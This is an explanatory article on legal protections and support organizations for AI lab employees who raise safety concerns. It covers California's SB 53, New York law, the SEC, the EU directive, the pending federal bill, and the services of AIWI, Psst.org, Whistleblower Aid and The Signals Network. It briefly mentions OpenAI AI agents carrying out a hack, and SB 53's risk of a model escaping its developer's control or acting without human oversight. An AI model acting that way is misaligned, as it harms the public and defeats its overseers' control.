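# Whistleblower support organizations for AI lab employees

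## What does the law protect, and why are AI lab employees told to see a lawyer first?

Whistleblower support organizations are nonprofits that give whistleblowers legal, technical, financial, security or media help. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization. Four of these nonprofits take questions or cases from the staff of AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. They are the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, formerly OAISIS), Psst.org, Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network.

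The standard advice to a worried employee is to see a lawyer in confidence before making any disclosure, because legal protection is patchy. A disclosure here means passing non-public information about a concern to a manager, regulator, legislator, journalist or the public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad exit contracts. These combined a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing an employer's confidential information, with a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticizing the company, even using public facts. Staff who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the terms would have indefinitely barred signers from criticizing OpenAI.

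Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In response to press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms or include them in future contracts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also dropped the threat to take back equity.

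All of this was voluntary, though. LawAI, a legal research group, points out in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that the law did not change and that any lab could still offer a similar contract, because US courts generally let adults sign away their rights. A court might well refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee would learn that only after the company had sued.

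In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signers asked AI companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Retaliation means punishing an employee for a disclosure, for example by dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members.

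The signers also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. This objection has shaped most of the debate since.

### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general federal statute protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated industry by industry, with separate statutes for railroad, aviation, nuclear, mining and food workers but none for AI workers.

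State law provides some additional protection. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only state whose law covers more than legal violations. That seems to slightly understate the protection available, since LawAI describes an Illinois statute that also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. California matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there, and its general statute covers only reports of suspected legal violations.

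Judges have added a backstop. In 44 states an employer may not fire someone for a reason that offends clear public policy. But courts have required the whistleblower to point to a specific statute that the employer broke, according to Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. (Psst.org and OAISIS published that paper jointly with two AI policy groups, so it is advocacy as well as analysis.)

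Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical lab whose own evaluation shows that users can trick a new model into planning devastating cyberattacks, with damage in the tens of millions of dollars. The lab adds flimsy safeguards, releases the model anyway and misdescribes the test results in public. Writing in mid-2025, they thought it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, though a creative prosecutor might be able to make a charge hold up after a disaster. They also thought that an employee who told a government agency in confidence might have no recourse if the lab fired them. California has since changed the answer, though by less than one might hope.

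### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry, but not contractors. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* lists the permitted recipients: a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages. The version on FindLaw also provides for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, paid to the employee.

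The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually SB 53, added a second layer for dangers that break no law. It is a thin one. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". That term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arrive by one of three routes:

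- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The main worry in LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* is that nobody can work out in advance whether a risk meets the law's threshold. A risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, and neither does a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents, or of any human-directed attack, however large. The cyberattack hypothetical does not qualify for two reasons, since the damage is too small and a person directs the attack.

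The catastrophic-risk clause also protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks a broad reading of this definition would include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would include a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide which applies. The clause excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. An earlier draft included contractors, with a higher threshold of 100 casualties. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

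Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

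The law's remedies are better than its scope. A court can order a quick injunction and award legal fees. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. This burden on the company matters because employers rarely admit to retaliating. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company gave an unrelated reason, sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A child-safety concern also wouldn't normally meet the catastrophic-risk definition, so she might not get the easier burden of proof under that clause.

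For most staff, the more useful part of SB 53 is probably the set of duties it places on large developers. They must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and they may not make materially false statements about the risk or their compliance. Because breaching these duties is illegal, any employee who reports a suspected breach to the government or a manager can rely on section 1102.5, whether or not they count as "covered". An employee with a vague worry about safety can therefore report a legal violation if the company has failed to do something it promised in writing.

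### New York, the SEC and Europe

New York's general statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough, far below California's threshold of more than 50 people. Workers can sue for reinstatement, back pay and a civil penalty, but they must normally make a good-faith effort to alert the employer before going to a public body.

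In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints (FingerLakes1.com, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). She named no company. Two months later she set up a unit to protect residents from AI harms (Compliance Week, *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down*, 2026). The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly. Like SB 53, it will give employees more violations to report. But James's invitation to report does not itself protect workers from retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco can use the portal, but section 740 is a New York employment law, so she would want to know how California treats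 a report to another state's official.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, runs the best-funded whistleblower program. Anyone with original information about a securities violation can report it and may receive a share of the penalties, usually 10 to 30 percent if the penalties exceed $1 million. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. The Dodd-Frank Act prohibits retaliation against people who report to the SEC and provides reinstatement and double back pay as remedies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud to a supervisor. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids contracts or any other actions that impede people from reporting possible violations to the agency.

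OpenAI employees invoked that rule in a July 2024 complaint. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees alleged that the company imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made staff waive whistleblower awards, and required them to get consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The case was still unresolved in June 2025. The complaint also argued that securities law covers safety because a company that breaks its public safety commitments misleads its investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that this theory would not reach a lab that built something very dangerous without having made any safety promises, since it would not have misled anyone.

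The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors, trainees, volunteers and former staff, and it also protects their relatives. The report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed field, and the EU's AI Act extends this to breaches of the act itself. People may report internally or to an authority. They may also go public under certain conditions, for example if earlier reports led nowhere or if they reasonably see an imminent danger to the public interest. None of the US statutes above protects going public in this way. An employer that punishes someone who reported must prove it had other grounds, and member states set the penalties for breaking these rules.

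Protection under the directive still depends on a breach of law, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods. An employee in Europe who reports that the tests are inadequate may therefore already be alleging a breach of law. It is unclear how far this helps someone with a Californian employment contract.

### The federal bills

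The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, would close the main gap in the law. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, or colleagues with power to act. A worker who won a retaliation case would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. The ban on retaliation also extends to the terms of "post-employment", which would seem to cover the kind of leverage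 OpenAI had over departing staff.

Federal employees have worked under the danger standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required a catastrophe under it before anyone may speak up.

The complaint procedure is a weaker part of the bill. Complaints would go first to the Department of Labor, under rules borrowed from the aviation whistleblower statute. Wilson and colleagues report that under that system, the department's investigation took nearly four years in the case of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing. To address such delays, the bill would let workers take their case to a federal court, with a jury, if they have no final decision after 180 days.

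Bullock and Arnold support the bill but acknowledge that it probably doesn't protect disclosures about highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. The bill also doesn't create an office to receive reports. LawAI had urged Congress to include one, partly so that warnings would reach someone who could understand them.

The industry usually objects that protecting whistleblowers could expose trade secrets, information that is commercially valuable because a company keeps it secret. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a rival could hire away one employee and get the algorithms too. Publicizing a dangerous capability could also help someone copy it. Supporters reply that the bill doesn't protect disclosures to competitors or the press, and Wilson and colleagues add that a finding of serious risk need not reveal how the model works.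 That seems a good answer to the fear of leaks to rivals.

Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or an attorney, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Senate bill protects only "lawful" acts and does not mention trade secrets. If an employee gave an agency technical files about a danger that broke no law, the company might argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore not protected by the bill.

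Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee that holds it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracker page updated in June 2026, still listed the May 2025 referral to committee as the latest action. That same month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation. In early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had enacted any of the three.

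### One concern, four listeners

Suppose an engineer at a large California lab thinks her company's tests for bioweapon risk are too weak to catch anything. No law sets a standard for such tests. What she can safely say depends on whom she tells and whether she also believes the company has broken a written commitment.

| She tells | "The tests are too weak" | "The company skipped tests that its published framework promises" |
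|---|---|---|
| Her manager | SB 53 protects her only if she is a covered employee and the danger reaches the catastrophic threshold | Section 1102.5 protects her, whatever her role |
| The state attorney general | The same conditions apply, and trade-secret immunity is doubtful | Section 1102.5 protects her, and trade-secret immunity is available if she reports in confidence |
| A journalist | Neither statute protects her, and the company may sue over the NDA or trade secrets | The same |
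| An outside researcher | The same as for a journalist | The same |

The disclosure in the last row is easy to make by mistake. Asking a knowledgeable friend at a university whether the tests look adequate feels like due diligence rather than leaking. But the friend is not an official, an attorney or a manager, so if the question contains confidential details, the engineer has made an unprotected disclosure before deciding whether to disclose anything.

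She also can't easily tell which column she is in. To find out, she has to compare the published framework with what the company actually did and judge whether her job makes her "covered". A lawyer may be able to move her from the middle column to the right-hand one on the same facts. This has to happen before she talks to a journalist, because she can't take back what she has said.

An engineer whose concern is legally protected can still give her employer a case against her by copying a folder to a personal drive before she reports. Section 1102.5, as published in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), does not stop an employer from acting against someone who violates trade-secret confidentiality. The federal immunity does not excuse breaking into files the employee had no right to open.

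Legal advice can also free people to report. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee believed that going to the government would have breached the company's confidentiality agreements. For a suspected violation of law, that is probably wrong, since section 1102.5 bars employers from adopting a policy against such reports and the SEC has its own rule against contracts that prevent people from reporting to it. An hour with a lawyer would correct this mistake, though a few quotations can't show how common it is.

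Seeing a lawyer first has drawbacks. A lawyer's duty is to the client, who is often safest staying silent, even though silence may be bad for everyone else. Finding a lawyer also takes time, which an employee may not have if the danger is imminent.

### What privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege generally prevents opponents and courts from demanding, as evidence, a client's confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. It can apply from the first consultation, even if the lawyer never takes the case. The privilege and the trade-secret immunity together make a lawyer about the safest outsider for the engineer to talk to. The immunity still requires a suspected violation, so it makes sense to begin in general terms and let the lawyer say what detail is needed.

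Attorney-client privilege protects an employee's conversations with her lawyer, but not the facts they discuss. The company's lawyers can still ask her under oath what she saw, and a company document does not become privileged because she gave her attorney a copy. Forwarding the advice to a friend can forfeit the protection, and privilege never covers advice sought to further a crime or fraud. The company's own lawyers are no substitute for a personal attorney, because they represent the company. Using a work device can also defeat privilege. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that emails an employee had sent her attorney from a work computer were not privileged.

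A promise of confidentiality is weaker than legal privilege. It binds the person who makes it, but a court can often override it. In its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organizations, AIWI warns people who ask for help choosing one that the conversation is not legally privileged and could come out in later proceedings. It tells them to leave out the details of their concern. Encryption protects messages from eavesdroppers, but a court can still order the recipient to disclose them.

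A lawyer usually can't judge whether the bioweapon tests are too weak. AIWI's Third Opinion service puts such questions to experts without sharing the confidential details. Psst.org runs an information escrow, which holds a person's report unused until a set condition is met, such as a second report about the same matter.

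## How can an employee test a concern before disclosing it?

An engineer who thinks her lab's bioweapon tests are too weak may be right, or she may be unaware of something another team knows. AIWI and Psst.org both built services for people who are unsure whether their concerns are justified.

### AIWI and its host

AIWI began in early 2024 as OAISIS. According to AIWI, its leaders, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, are former technology entrepreneurs with a background in AI safety and open-source software. They approached Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a Berlin association that has supported German whistleblowers since 2006, and set up the project with it, according to the association's *Rechenschaftsbericht und Jahresabschluss 2024*.

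The association still hosts AIWI, which describes itself as an independent nonprofit project. AIWI also gives a London address in its webinar privacy notice, which could matter to anyone wondering which country's courts might demand AIWI's records.

AIWI depends on donations, mostly from one donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder recommends where the money goes. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025* shows that the project received about €265,000 in 2025, some 85 percent of it from this fund. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists the donor as National Philanthropic Trust UK. The trust manages other people's donations, so the original donor remains unknown.

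AIWI spent about €160,000 that year, added two paid staff and ended with reserves for roughly eight months of spending. Its reliance on one grant is a risk. The same host had to cut back a project for environmental whistleblowers in 2025 when its main grant ran out.

### How Third Opinion works

AIWI's first service was Third Opinion. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) announced it on December 12 as a way for AI professionals to get confidential guidance on technical, ethical and organizational worries. It only helps people judge whether what they are seeing is cause for concern, and doesn't handle disclosures. AIWI argues that labs benefit too, since fewer employees will go public with false alarms.

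*Third Opinion*, AIWI's guide to the service as of August 2025, explains the process through a fictional employee named Tom. His company, Omega AI Labs, runs evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves) but doesn't publish them. Tom suspects this is inadequate for a company of its size, and he doesn't want outsiders to learn that Omega does this.

1. Tom opens Third Opinion's form on his own computer through Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. He asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?"
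2. The form gives him login details. AIWI stores no email address and can't notify him of a reply, so he has to keep checking.
3. AIWI's staff offer him an anonymous call, with the camera off and no real name, and help him rewrite the question.
4. Together they choose the experts. Tom suggests two independent researchers and AIWI adds a third. Each expert must accept confidentiality terms before seeing the question.
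5. AIWI collects the answers over three weeks and relays them through the same tool. Tom can send follow-up questions this way too.
6. Tom decides what to do next. In the example, he uses the answers to persuade his team to change its policy. If he were still worried, AIWI could refer him to a support organization that can hear confidential details under legal privilege.
7. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

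In July 2026 AIWI still described the same sequence, with more help at the referral stage. Where the law allows, it introduces the experts to the support organization, and it helps find money for the employee's costs.

The rewriting in step 3 provides most of the protection. In Tom's first version, the words "my lab" suggest that some lab is holding back its evaluations, which is what he wants to hide. The new version covers which factors should decide whether a lab publishes, when it should or shouldn't, and what leading labs have done in public, and it includes nothing from inside Omega. Tom then compares the answers with what he knows, and no outsider needs to see that comparison.

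The first two rows below adapt AIWI's own examples. The third applies the method to the engineer with the bioweapon tests.

| What the employee knows | What the employee can ask | What the employee must judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| The lab does not publish its evaluations | Which factors should decide whether a lab publishes? | Whether those factors apply to this lab |
| An exit contract puts vested equity at risk | Which non-disparagement terms would be unusual or possibly illegal? | Whether this contract contains such terms |
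| The bioweapon tests look weak | What must a credible test for bioweapon risk include? | Whether the missing parts matter for this model |

AIWI suggests that before sending a question, employees consider whether a knowledgeable teammate who read it could work out who wrote it.

### Where Third Opinion can fall short

That check can remove the details needed for a useful answer. Tom's case is easy because outside researchers can discuss publishing evaluations without knowing anything about Omega. Suppose instead the engineer finds that some of the test questions had leaked into the model's training data. If she asks whether this is bad practice, the experts will say yes, which she already knew. She needs to know whether this much leakage spoils the result of this particular test, but only a few colleagues may know enough to ask that.

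AIWI acknowledges that vague questions may get generic answers, or none. It tells people to be as specific as anonymity allows, helps with the wording, and suggests asking what thresholds or warning signs would warrant immediate escalation. Follow-up questions can narrow the question further. Even so, some concerns will be too specific to disguise.

When a question involves sensitive details, it is better to involve a lawyer, who can hear them under privilege and decide what an expert may safely see. The lawyer can then use Third Opinion for the employee, because AIWI accepts questions from attorneys as well as insiders. AIWI says support organizations can also ask for its experts.

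AIWI itself can't offer legal privilege. When it launched the service, it warned that a court might force it to hand over any conversation it had not yet deleted. To limit this risk, it asks people not to send names or confidential facts, keeps the data on its own encrypted server in Germany, and deletes it on schedule. This works well if people follow the rules, but a frightened employee might put too much in the first message, before anyone has helped with the wording. The deletion schedule also doesn't cover an expert's memory or notes.

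AIWI also says it can't guarantee anonymity, because much of the risk lies on the user's device. It recommends using a private computer, a public network the person doesn't often use, and a locally run language model to disguise their writing style. Whistleblower-Netzwerk reports that in 2025 AIWI built an early version of its own tool for disguising writing style.

AIWI promises to choose experts who have no meaningful involvement in any organization related to the employee's own, but it asks her only what type of organization she works for. So it presumably has to avoid anyone with ties to similar companies, or rely on the employee to spot a conflict. By default, she doesn't learn who the experts are. She can ask for their names, which AIWI shares if the experts agree. She can also refuse to let anyone unnamed see her question.

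Experts may also let a question inform their own research, as long as they conceal its source. AIWI argues that no other rule would work, because anyone qualified to answer was probably already studying the problem.

Gathering answers can take several weeks, although AIWI says it will try to move faster if time is short. An engineer whose lab plans to release the model within days would do better to call a lawyer. AIWI says it probably won't have a suitable expert on hand for a given question, so it recruits experts case by case and invites the employee to suggest names. It does not guarantee that it will find someone or that the answer will be correct.

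Employees who don't need an expert panel can attend AIWI's free one-hour webinars on the common traits of concerns that may be worth speaking up about. AIWI's Contact Hub profiles seven support organizations, listing the countries and subjects they cover and what they charge. AIWI also collects past cases, and it campaigns for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies.

### Psst.org and the problem of going first

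An outside expert can tell the engineer what a good test looks like, but not whether a colleague has the rest of the evidence. Psst's founders set out to solve the second problem.

Jennifer Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras founded the nonprofit in September 2024. Gibson, a human rights lawyer, had run the whistleblower protection program at The Signals Network, where Petras headed operations. Scorah had co-founded Lioness, which helped people tell their stories about employers. They raised seed money from the Silicon Valley Community Fund and individual donors whom they declined to name, according to *Whisper Networking* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

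Gibson told CJR about three Meta insiders who each knew part of how the company was moderating posts about the war in Gaza. They worked separately, two with different journalists and one with a civil society group, and the story never came out. She calls this the "first mover problem," in which several people may share a concern but never find each other because nobody wants to risk a career by speaking first.

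Ed Pierson, who blew the whistle on Boeing's 737 MAX, also thinks that connecting with other Boeing employees might have revealed a fuller picture earlier and potentially saved lives, according to ASML's *Selfhood in the Shadows*. Pierson sits on Psst's board, so he is not neutral, but the problem he describes is plausible in any large company that divides up its information.

### What happens inside the Safe

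An employee can test a concern through Psst's information escrow, the Safe, an encrypted online deposit box that opened on January 20, 2025. She first sees warnings about work devices, work networks and employer software on personal devices. She can ask for a free lawyer immediately, or deposit her information and hear from Psst only if someone else raises a similar concern. She can stay anonymous either way. Psst's *Safe* gives a target of three business days for answering requests for help.

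To see how waiting might work, suppose Ana and Ben work at the same AI lab and have never met. Ana runs safety tests and knows that her team skipped half of them before a release. She doesn't know whether another team ran the skipped tests later. Ben drafts the lab's public safety reports. Before any results had arrived, his manager told him to write that testing was complete, but Ben thinks this may just have been sloppy timing.

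Suppose Ana deposits a concern with Psst in March and chooses to wait. She picks her industry, employer and the subject of her concern from drop-down menus. In June, Ben does the same. Psst's lawyers see that the menu choices match and contact each of them. If both consent, the lawyers put them in touch. Together, their accounts suggest that the lab made a false statement about its safety testing. SB 53 may forbid that, so their two vague worries could become a suspected violation that California law protects them for reporting.

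Small details could prevent this match. If Ana chose "AI safety" and Ben chose "fraud", a careful lawyer might still connect their concerns, but a simple automatic system would not. Two people at a big lab can also be matched wrongly if they choose the same labels for unrelated problems.

Psst loosely modeled the Safe on Callisto Vault, which matches college students' reports of sexual assault by unique identifiers of the perpetrator, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Matching reports is harder for the Safe because two engineers may describe the same problem in quite different terms.

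### If nobody else comes forward

If there is no match, Psst leaves the deposit alone and the lab carries on as before. Ana can change her mind and ask for a lawyer, and she should if the danger is urgent, because nobody will learn about it from an unread deposit.

Ana's chances depend heavily on how many other people use the Safe. Suppose she and nine other people at the lab each know part of the problem. If each of the nine has a 1 percent chance of making a deposit, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, it rises to 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 percent. These figures are illustrative and assume that every deposit about the problem gets the right label.

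So far the Safe is probably nearer the low end. In its first year, Psst received roughly 100 requests for support, including 55 submissions through a test version of the Safe, Gibson told GIJN. These came from across technology companies and government, which leaves few from any one lab. She said the system had found at least one match, but she couldn't give details. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. The Safe therefore seems to have worked mainly as a secure way to reach a lawyer, which is useful even if matches remain rare.

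### Who can read a deposit

The Safe encrypts deposits before they reach Psst, but a lawyer there has access to the key. According to the Safe's front page, the legal team uses the depositor's answers to a few questions to determine whether to decrypt the deposit and contact her. A person who chooses to wait is therefore trusting the lawyers not to read her text, even though they have the technical means to do so.

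TIME reported other limits when the Safe opened. An opponent could sue Psst to try to get the key. The Safe runs in a web browser, so it is slightly more exposed to attack than an app such as Signal. Users have to move to Signal for follow-up conversations. Legal privilege covers what the Safe holds, but that protects people only against opponents who respect the law. A company might also argue that someone who deposits information and asks for nothing has not yet sought legal advice, so privilege may be less certain than if she had requested a consultation.

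Gibson accepts that there are risks but argues that the status quo is worse. She also wants to take herself out of the process, so that no human reads a deposit until a match exists. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on a design for this, which encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and spreads them across independent servers. The servers release the fragments to the recipient only when enough reports carry the same company name and issue label. Part of the process can run in a sealed area of a processor that even the operating system can't inspect. Depositors could then rely less on Psst's promises, though they would still need to trust that the servers' operators weren't colluding.

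The lab also designed ways for a depositor to prove where she works without giving her name. This matters because a company's investigator could pose as a worried colleague and make a false deposit to draw out the real one. Lawyers and the consent rule stand in the way, but a drop-down menu can't show that Ben really works with Ana. ASML built three checks:

- One confirms that the person is connecting from the company's network, while disguising the fact that she is contacting a server run by Psst.
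- A browser extension confirms that her LinkedIn account lists a verified work email address, without collecting her name.
- The third has her send a coded message, disguised as a grocery list, from her work email. The server then checks the email's digital signature.

The first and third conflict somewhat with Psst's own advice to stay off work devices and networks. Disguising the message as a grocery list may get it past an employer's monitoring software, but the strange list would remain in the company's email records. The LinkedIn check looks safer for that reason, at least for people who have already verified a work address there.

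ASML has released these tools as prototypes and demonstrations. Psst's *About US* advertises for an engineer to build the next version of the Safe with secure hardware and better authentication. Psst lists encrypted matching as a feature of upcoming versions, so anyone using the current one relies on the lawyers.

### Psst's legal, financial and media help

An employee who doesn't want to wait can tick a box in Psst.org's Safe to request a consultation. The first conversation is free, confidential and privileged, and can be anonymous, according to *Psst.org*, the organization's profile in AIWI's guide to funding. The first message should describe the concern and give a safe way to reply, such as a Signal number. It should not include documents or classified information.

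Psst may also cover costs such as lawyers, court fees, investigations, security, mental health support and living expenses during a case, sometimes before the person has to pay them. It decides case by case and gives priority to concerns about AI and other technology. Current and former technology workers anywhere in the world can apply, though GIJN found that Psst offered the service only in English.

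If a client wants to go to the press, Psst develops the story first and then takes it to a journalist who knows the subject. Its first case involved former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching AI to oil companies while promoting AI's ability to cut carbon emissions. Gibson told TIME that acting as a group made it harder for Microsoft to identify and punish any one source. Psst also advised Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, and found an employment lawyer to take his lawsuit against Meta at no cost to him.

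Psst lists two lawyers: Gibson, who is licensed in California, and a staff attorney licensed in New York and Washington, D.C. Those licenses cover the states where many AI lab employees work. Gibson is based in the United Kingdom but is a US lawyer, so a researcher in London would probably need another lawyer for questions about British employment law. When Psst can't help, it tries to refer people to a lawyer in their own jurisdiction or to another support organization.

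## Who represents and supports an employee who decides to disclose?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when OpenAI let METR examine records of a hack by its own AI agents. He says the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR.

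It is unclear whether the three count as whistleblowers, since they deny sharing anything confidential. But their case shows why an employee who decides to disclose needs help with more than wording a complaint.

An employee who decides to disclose has to choose the right recipient. California law doesn't protect disclosures to outside AI safety groups, and *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thought it probably shouldn't. She also needs security advice. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with a researcher at another safety group. Encryption doesn't help once an employer is looking at the unlocked phone, and the disappearing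 messages may themselves have looked suspicious.

Legal fees for a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees*. Some lawyers will instead work for 15 to 30 percent of whatever the government recovers, but only if a recovery is likely. An employee who wants to go public will also need press contacts.

Psst.org, Whistleblower Aid, The Signals Network and a legal defense fund run by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) each provide some of this support. AIWI's profiles of the last three show how their help differs.

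| What she needs | Whistleblower Aid | The Signals Network | LASST's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer | Its own lawyers and outside firms | Its own lawyers and referrals | Free advice, and grants for outside lawyers |
| Living costs | No | Short-term only | No |
| Security | Yes | Yes, including safe housing | No |
| Press help | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost to her | Free, apart from a small share of any SEC award | Free | Free |

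### Whistleblower Aid

John Tye, himself a former whistleblower, founded Whistleblower Aid in 2017 with Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer. As a State Department official, Tye had learned in a classified briefing that the National Security Agency was using a legal loophole to collect Americans' communications without a warrant. In 2014 he reported this to the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of both agencies and to the congressional intelligence committees. He also wrote an article for *The Washington Post*, which he first submitted to the government so it could check for secrets. He told the journalist Julia Angwin, in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), that he had spent about $13,000 on lawyers and was lucky to have the money.

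Whistleblower Aid helps only with lawful disclosures. It tells people never to send it classified information and says it will never help anyone leak it. It directs people who hold such information to investigators with the right security clearance. An AI lab employee who works on a military contract would therefore need to describe her job in general terms first and let the lawyers find a cleared recipient.

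AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid* reports that about half of the organization's cases are in technology. According to the profile, the organization can take a case where lawbreaking isn't clear, as long as someone suspects it. So the engineer who thinks her lab's bioweapon tests are too weak would probably have a better chance if she also believed the company had broken its published framework. Whistleblower Aid's lawyers are licensed in Washington, D.C., Maryland, New York and Connecticut. They could help her file with a federal agency, but she would also need a California lawyer for a retaliation claim under that state's law.

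Whistleblower Aid's *Our Services*, a list from around the 2020 election, includes counseling, separate secure devices for talking to the lawyers, and in some cases temporary help with rent. AIWI now lists no financial support. The older list also states that Whistleblower Aid is not a criminal defense firm and generally can't defend someone whom prosecutors have already charged.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

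Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, is the organization's best-known client. She had already downloaded thousands of internal files when a mutual colleague suggested in 2021 that she call Tye. They spoke on Signal for about 20 minutes.

Tye's first advice to Haugen was to file with the SEC. She hesitated because she didn't want to be Facebook's adversary. Tye told The Markup he had argued that filing would trigger federal protection against retaliation and that the SEC was among the agencies most likely to act. She agreed, and eventually filed eight complaints alleging that Facebook had misled investors.

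This protection was uncertain because Haugen had left Facebook in May 2021 and, as Tye acknowledged, the statutes mostly concern punishments such as firing and demotion. He expected courts to protect former employees too, because they had done so under similar laws. But he still worried that the company might bring a frivolous lawsuit, which could be ruinous even if it failed.

Whistleblower Aid then assembled a team to redact the documents before they went to Congress. It also hired three law firms and a public relations firm. That autumn *The Wall Street Journal* published a series based on the documents, and in early October Haugen revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* and testified to the Senate. According to The Information, Whistleblower Aid managed the media rollout, helped organize the hearing and flew her to Washington. Tye told Gizmodo that his team also helped her prepare to testify.

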